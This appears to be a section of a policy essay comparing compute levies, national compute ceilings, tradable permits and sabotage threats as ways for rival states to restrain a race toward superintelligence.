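Both mixtures have the weakness of a levy, since compute still rises with V, but it rises much less than under a flat levy. In return, a state that badly wants more compute can buy it openly. Its rival sees the purchase and can match it, whereas a secret breach of a strict cap might go unnoticed until the cheating state had pulled ahead. A low fee does little to keep states under the ceiling, but a high fee still needs good inspectors, because a state will prefer to pay only if it expects hiding a unit to cost more than the fee.

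Existing treaty proposals have room for a levy alongside a cap. Three of the drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compared require licences or monitoring for training runs above a compute threshold and ban runs above 100 times that threshold. A charge that rose with compute between the two thresholds would discourage large runs that the ban doesn't cover.

### Ceilings for states, permits for companies

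Governments could also agree on a ceiling for each country and enforce it at home with taxes or permits. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments follow "Plan A", acting together to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), countries in the plan cap their production of compute and robots, and companies buy tradable permits at auction. The paper treats this as equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a basic income, since the plan shares the proceeds among citizens. It adds that permits would be harder to evade than a tax, because companies must buy them before they build anything.

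The cap in Plan A is meant to slow growth, and Rodriguez and Cox describe it as a limit of one doubling a year. Neither country loses rank as long as both ceilings double together. At that rate, compute would still grow 32-fold in five years.

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph describes how permits might work inside a country. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the compute available for them. Independent evaluators would set a multiplier for each developer, so one with strong safeguards might need only half the usual number of permits for the same run. Random audits and rising penalties would make compliance cheaper than evasion. He concedes that developers might split up their work to stay below the threshold, and that Europe's carbon market issued too many permits at first and had to tighten its cap.

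Multipliers could cause trouble in a treaty. If American evaluators halved the requirement for every American company, a ceiling of 25 permits would allow 50 units of compute, and China would have to trust evaluators it did not choose. A treaty could avoid this by counting compute instead of permits and letting each government decide how to share it out at home.

The method for handing out permits also matters. *AI Cap-and-Trade* describes two common ways to give them away free. Grandfathering gives each company permits for a fixed fraction of its past use. Benchmarking gives each company a set number of permits per unit of output, with no limit on output, so the total number of permits can rise with demand. Benchmarking suits a government that wants efficiency, which is the aim in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, but it would not keep a country under a ceiling.

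Whatever method a government used, scarce permits would push companies to develop better algorithms. The same paper argues that American chip controls had this effect on the Chinese company DeepSeek, which sharply cut its training and running costs. Inspectors would then have to deal with better algorithms loosening the cap.

Rival states should probably not be allowed to trade permits with each other. Suppose two states have 25 permits each, and V is 4,000 for the first and 400 for the second. After subtracting the cost of the chip, a permit is worth 79 to the first state and 7 to the second. They could agree on a price for every permit, and the first state would end up with all 50. In a carbon market, it is good for permits to go to the buyer who values them most, but here it would let one state buy victory in the race.

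A national ceiling also protects the agreement from domestic politics. Faivre and Cen warn that well-funded AI companies may get a tax weakened before it takes effect, while the people it would help are too scattered to resist. If companies persuaded their government to lower a domestic levy, the country would still have to meet its ceiling some other way.

The United States has so far adopted a weaker rule than any of these. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they work. In Gan's model of racing companies, requiring more safety research reduces the risk less than agreeing on a pace does. If every company had to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, they would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%,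 and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. If they instead kept safety research at 5% but agreed on the pace that suited them all, the chance would fall to 6%.

### Threats in place of rules

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of an agreed levy or cap. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that no great power will let a rival gain control of the world through AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that comes close, first with covert cyberattacks and possibly later with strikes on its data centres. They think no state will try if each one knows this would happen. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to the centre that Hendrycks directs, wants the United States to improve its intelligence on foreign AI projects and develop cyber weapons that could deter the riskiest ones.

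A threat of sabotage requires no signed agreement or inspections. But like a levy, it restrains states less as V grows. Suppose each state expects a three-in-four chance that sabotage would wipe out any lead it gained. Being ahead is then worth only a quarter as much, and each state buys as much compute as it would under a levy of 3. When V is 4,000, each still buys 250 units. To hold each state to 25 units, sabotage would have to succeed 39 times out of 40.

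Sabotage has rarely been that reliable. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium. Attackers also have to find a project before they can damage it, so sabotage faces the same time limits as a cap. And without an agreement, neither state knows exactly how much compute would provoke an attack. A leader who guessed wrong could start a war over a project that a treaty would have allowed.

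Plan A uses threats to support an agreement. Buteau's *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* summarises it as the two sides arranging their large data centres so that, if the deal collapsed, the chips could be disabled or destroyed before either side gained a decisive advantage. This would answer one objection to leaving chips in place under a treaty, which is that a state could start racing again within days. But each government would be giving its rival a way to shut down computers that its hospitals and banks might depend on. It would have to trust the rival to use that power only if the agreement failed, and not to win some other dispute.
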